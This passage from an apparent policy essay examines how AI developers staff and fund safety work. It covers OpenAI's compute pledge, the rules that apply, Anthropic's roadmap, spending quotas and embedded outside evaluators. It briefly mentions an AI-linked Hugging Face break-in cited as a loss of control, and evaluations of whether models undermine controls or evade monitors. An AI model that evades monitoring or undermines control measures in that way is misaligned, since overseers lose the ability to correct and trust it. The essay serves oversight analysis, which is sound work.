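The pledge covered computing power "secured to date", which fixed the amount in July 2023. If OpenAI had ten times as much computing power by 2027, the pledge would cover only 2% of it. OpenAI also pledged the computing power to the problem rather than to one team. It called the new Superalignment team its chief research bet but expected many teams to contribute. OpenAI could therefore argue that other teams' work counts, and that it still has time because the four years end in July 2027. It would have more trouble counting the computing power it now uses to monitor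 its models, because the announcement described the new team's work as additional to safety work on current models.

OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, a Fortune article, Kahn (2024) reported that about half a dozen people familiar with the team said it had never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more in between. These people said senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. The team, which had about 25 members at the end, published some research, but one source said the shortage of computing power had held back its more ambitious ideas.

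The sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs, equity or both. They disagreed about when the trouble began. Most said it got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023, while one said the team had been short of computing power from the start. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, supported the main claim under his own name when he wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

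OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, had already replied to Leike in public, thanking him and writing that OpenAI had to "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". As Kahn reports it, their reply didn't address the missing computing power.

One source told Kahn that nobody had explained how to calculate the 20%. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023 and so had to provide 20 over four years. On an even schedule, the team would have received about four units by the time OpenAI dissolved it. But the source thought the pledge could also have meant 1% or 2% in each of the first three years and the rest in the fourth, in which case one unit would have been enough. Kahn's reporting is therefore good evidence that the team didn't get what it expected, but weaker evidence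 that OpenAI broke the literal terms of its pledge.

OpenAI could have avoided most of this uncertainty by promising a specific number of chip-hours each quarter, listing the teams whose work counted, and letting someone outside the research department check the records.

### What laws and voluntary rules require

None of the main rules for AI developers sets a minimum number of assurance staff.

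| Instrument | What it requires that affects staffing | Who can check |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI | Management oversees the allocation of "appropriate" resources, including people, money and computing power, to those responsible for severe risks | The European Commission's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers publish a framework for catastrophic risks, covering "internal governance practices" among other things, and follow it | The state's attorney general |
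| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as California's law, after amendments | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Companies work with outside auditors or evaluators | The auditors or evaluators, on terms they agree with each company |
| Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* | Anthropic sets itself safety goals, most with dates, but gives no figure for staff or budget | Anthropic's full-time employees, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, who all receive the unredacted version |

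The EU code comes closest to a duty on staffing. It is voluntary, but developers can use it to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have all signed this chapter. The word "appropriate" makes it hard to enforce any particular number of staff. An official who found five evaluators at a company and thought it needed ten would have to show that five was too few for that company's risks. It would be easier to act against a company whose management had no record of discussing staffing.

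California's law could make a staffing promise binding. A company that wrote a staffing number into its framework would have to keep to it, or publish a revised framework and explain the change. But the maximum penalty is $1 million for each violation, and 100 assurance staff at $400,000 each cost $40 million a year, so the fine alone would not make the promise worth keeping. Companies also have a reason to leave staffing numbers out of their frameworks, because they must follow what they publish.

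SB 53 also protects employees who work on severe risks if they report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public. These employees are the most likely to know that a post is empty, but an empty post may not be a violation, and it may be hard to show that it is a danger until something goes wrong.

An audit law such as Illinois's brings in an outside auditor, who needs a standard to compare the company with. If the company's own plan calls for three evaluators, the auditor can confirm that it employs three, but may lack both the authority and the expertise to judge whether three are enough.

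The accord has no legal force. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes it as a pledge "to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators". This pledge gives outsiders a role in checking but does not specify how much assurance work they should expect.

Lawsuits may produce more information than any of these rules. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, and he blamed a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. A lawsuit about a company's priorities could force it to hand over staffing records that it would never publish.

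### A company that reports on its own goals

In its roadmap, Anthropic promises results rather than staff numbers. Its published list of changes records that in May 2026 it postponed the first phase of two ambitious security projects from 15 May to 30 September because it wanted the people and other resources for more urgent security work. In October it reported that it had "broadly" achieved its goals, although it had put little effort into physical security controls. A promise to keep a fixed number of people on those projects would have prevented Anthropic from reassigning them, even if the other work made the company safer.

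Anthropic met another goal early with automation. It had planned to build an internal team or system that could find weaknesses in its safeguards better than its bug bounties did. It tested an automated system on eight bounty questions against each of three generations of its biological weapons classifiers, for 24 combinations. The system beat the best human submission in 23 and equalled it in the other. It took one or two days each time, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. This improvement would not have counted toward a promise about head count.

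The weakness is that Anthropic sets the goals, judges the results and can drop a goal. In October it retired its goal on keeping Claude's behaviour in line with its constitution while it considered which alignment goals were most effective. It gave some sensible reasons, including that one new check of training data had found nothing that existing reviews missed. It also admitted testing its arguments about alignment less extensively than intended. Readers know about the shortfall only because Anthropic chose to publish it. Employees who have the unredacted roadmap can compare it with what they see at work, but may not be free to tell outsiders.

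### Should a third of the budget go to safety?

In a 2024 article in *Science*, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research and development budgets into safety and ethical use. They argued that capabilities were advancing quickly while many safety problems still needed research breakthroughs. They estimated that only 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety. Spending a third would make safety budgets comparable to capabilities budgets.

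These are good reasons for spending much more, but they don't show that the share should be a third. Under the allocation formula discussed earlier, the best share could be well above or below that, depending on how much harm the extra work prevents. The main advantage of a quota is that it could apply to every company, so none would lose ground to its rivals by complying.

The most serious objection is that companies could meet a quota by relabelling work. Suppose a company spends $900 million a year on research and development, including $60 million on teams whose only purpose is safety. To meet a quota of one third, or $300 million, it needs another $240 million. But it already spends $140 million on preference training, checks of training environments and reliability, all of which are arguably safety work. Counting that work brings its safety spending to $200 million. If it then moves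 $300 million of large training runs into a separate infrastructure budget, its research and development budget falls to $600 million, and it meets the quota without changing anyone's work.

A regulator could set the definitions and require companies to divide mixed work by an agreed rule. It could also apply Ren and colleagues' finding by refusing to count projects whose only result is a better score on a benchmark that mostly measures capability. But the regulator would have to revise the rules regularly as the work changed, and companies would know far more than the regulator about what each project was for.

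Promising a fixed sum avoids disputes about the total, but the promise still depends on what counts as safety. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. That averages $200 million a year for each company. If half of that went to staff who cost $500,000 a year each, it would pay for 200 people. But expecting to invest the money is not the same as committing to it, and the companies might have spent some of it on the same work anyway.

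A payment to an outside group is easier to confirm than a promise about staffing. OpenAI announced a $7.5 million grant to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent research created by the UK's AI Security Institute, and the fund can confirm whether the money arrived. But the grant is small and doesn't show how OpenAI divides its own staff.

### Measuring the work instead

A company could instead report whether the necessary work gets done. This would give credit for automation and make it less important to agree on who counts as assurance staff. Figures on completed work can also mislead, depending on how the company calculates them.

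A company can report no vacancies and still have too few staff. Suppose it needs someone on duty around the clock at each of three posts, which adds up to 504 hours a week. If it approves only ten jobs and fills them all, it has no vacancies, but ten people working 40 hours each cover only 400 hours. The other 104 hours, or 21% of the total, are uncovered. The company should therefore report uncovered hours, which it can't reduce by approving fewer jobs.

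The ratio of reviewers to developers did not show the problem at the software company that He and colleagues studied, but the share of changes that nobody reviewed would have. A manager could still lower that share by telling staff to approve changes without reading them. An auditor could test for this by planting harmless faults in a few changes and counting how many the reviewers catch.

The average time to fix a fault can look best when the hardest faults remain unfixed, because it counts only repaired faults. Suppose evaluators report ten serious faults, and engineers fix six in two days each but leave the other four open for 90 days. The average is two days for the repaired faults, but about 37 days if the company also counts the age of the open ones.

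The number of delayed releases means little without the number of delays that assurance staff asked for. Suppose two companies each delay two of their 20 releases. If evaluators asked for two delays at the first company and eight at the second, the second overruled its evaluators six times. It may have been right each time, so the record should also include the company's reasons for overruling them and any faults that appeared after release.

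These measures are harder to manipulate together than separately. A company that rushes its reviews to reduce the number of unreviewed changes should catch fewer of the planted faults. One that avoids delays by ignoring warnings should have more old faults unresolved. But the figures all come from the company's own records, so somebody has to be able to inspect those records.

### Are the promised outside evaluators in place?

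On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same and give the evaluators "employee-like access".

Until then, outside evaluators had often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and nobody can assess those by testing the model alone. Companies also controlled what evaluators could publish. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve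 its report.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes the terms. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and internal tools equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Employees can talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, except about customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can remove information in certain narrow categories. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified.

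METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. Others get less, and at the lowest level, groups such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio need Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, but it pays for Accenture's work, and the two companies also run a joint business group. Under Anthropic's own conditions, evaluators shouldn't be financially dependent on the company they examine. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, but its consultants still have a reason not to upset a business partner. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer.

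OpenAI's arrangements, announced on 16 November, fall short of Altman's pledge. Transluce, one of the four groups involved, writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI. It will publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI refused, and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive its full findings. METR's first assessment covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI itself acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was "less expansive" than METR had proposed.

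| Evaluator | Company | Work | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people for the whole company |
| Accenture | Anthropic | Embedded evaluation | Does other business with Anthropic |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine controls, over four months | Needs OpenAI's confirmation, or its own evidence, to publish what employees say |
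| METR | OpenAI | Bad behaviour in one large training run, then a test of monitors | Narrower than METR's proposal |
| Transluce | OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests, for six weeks from early December | Can't publish results for unreleased models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. He welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but notes that OpenAI presented it as part of its White House accord commitments without mentioning Altman's stronger promise. Boise State Public Radio reports that Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI fired in October, called that promise "an awkward overpromise". OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow their pilot with a more complete assessment with broader access in early 2027.

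Evaluators also need enough time and people to use their access. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days at OpenAI and so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. METR has since become better able to hire. Its August 2026 funding update reports that it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But it has six people at Anthropic, about one for every 880 employees. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. He works for a security vendor and has not seen the arrangement from inside, but the Hugging Face investigation supports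 his concern.

None of these evaluators has announced a study of staffing. METR might be able to do one at Anthropic, because safety practices are within its remit and staffing isn't among the subjects that employees must keep from it. It could choose 20 tasks that Anthropic's safety depends on, ask who is responsible for each, and check rotas and work records to see whether those people have time to do it. This wouldn't require counting the whole company's staff. Anthropic might object to publishing the number of people who guard its model weights, since an attacker could use that information. But METR could report how many of the 20 tasks had nobody to do them without naming the tasks.
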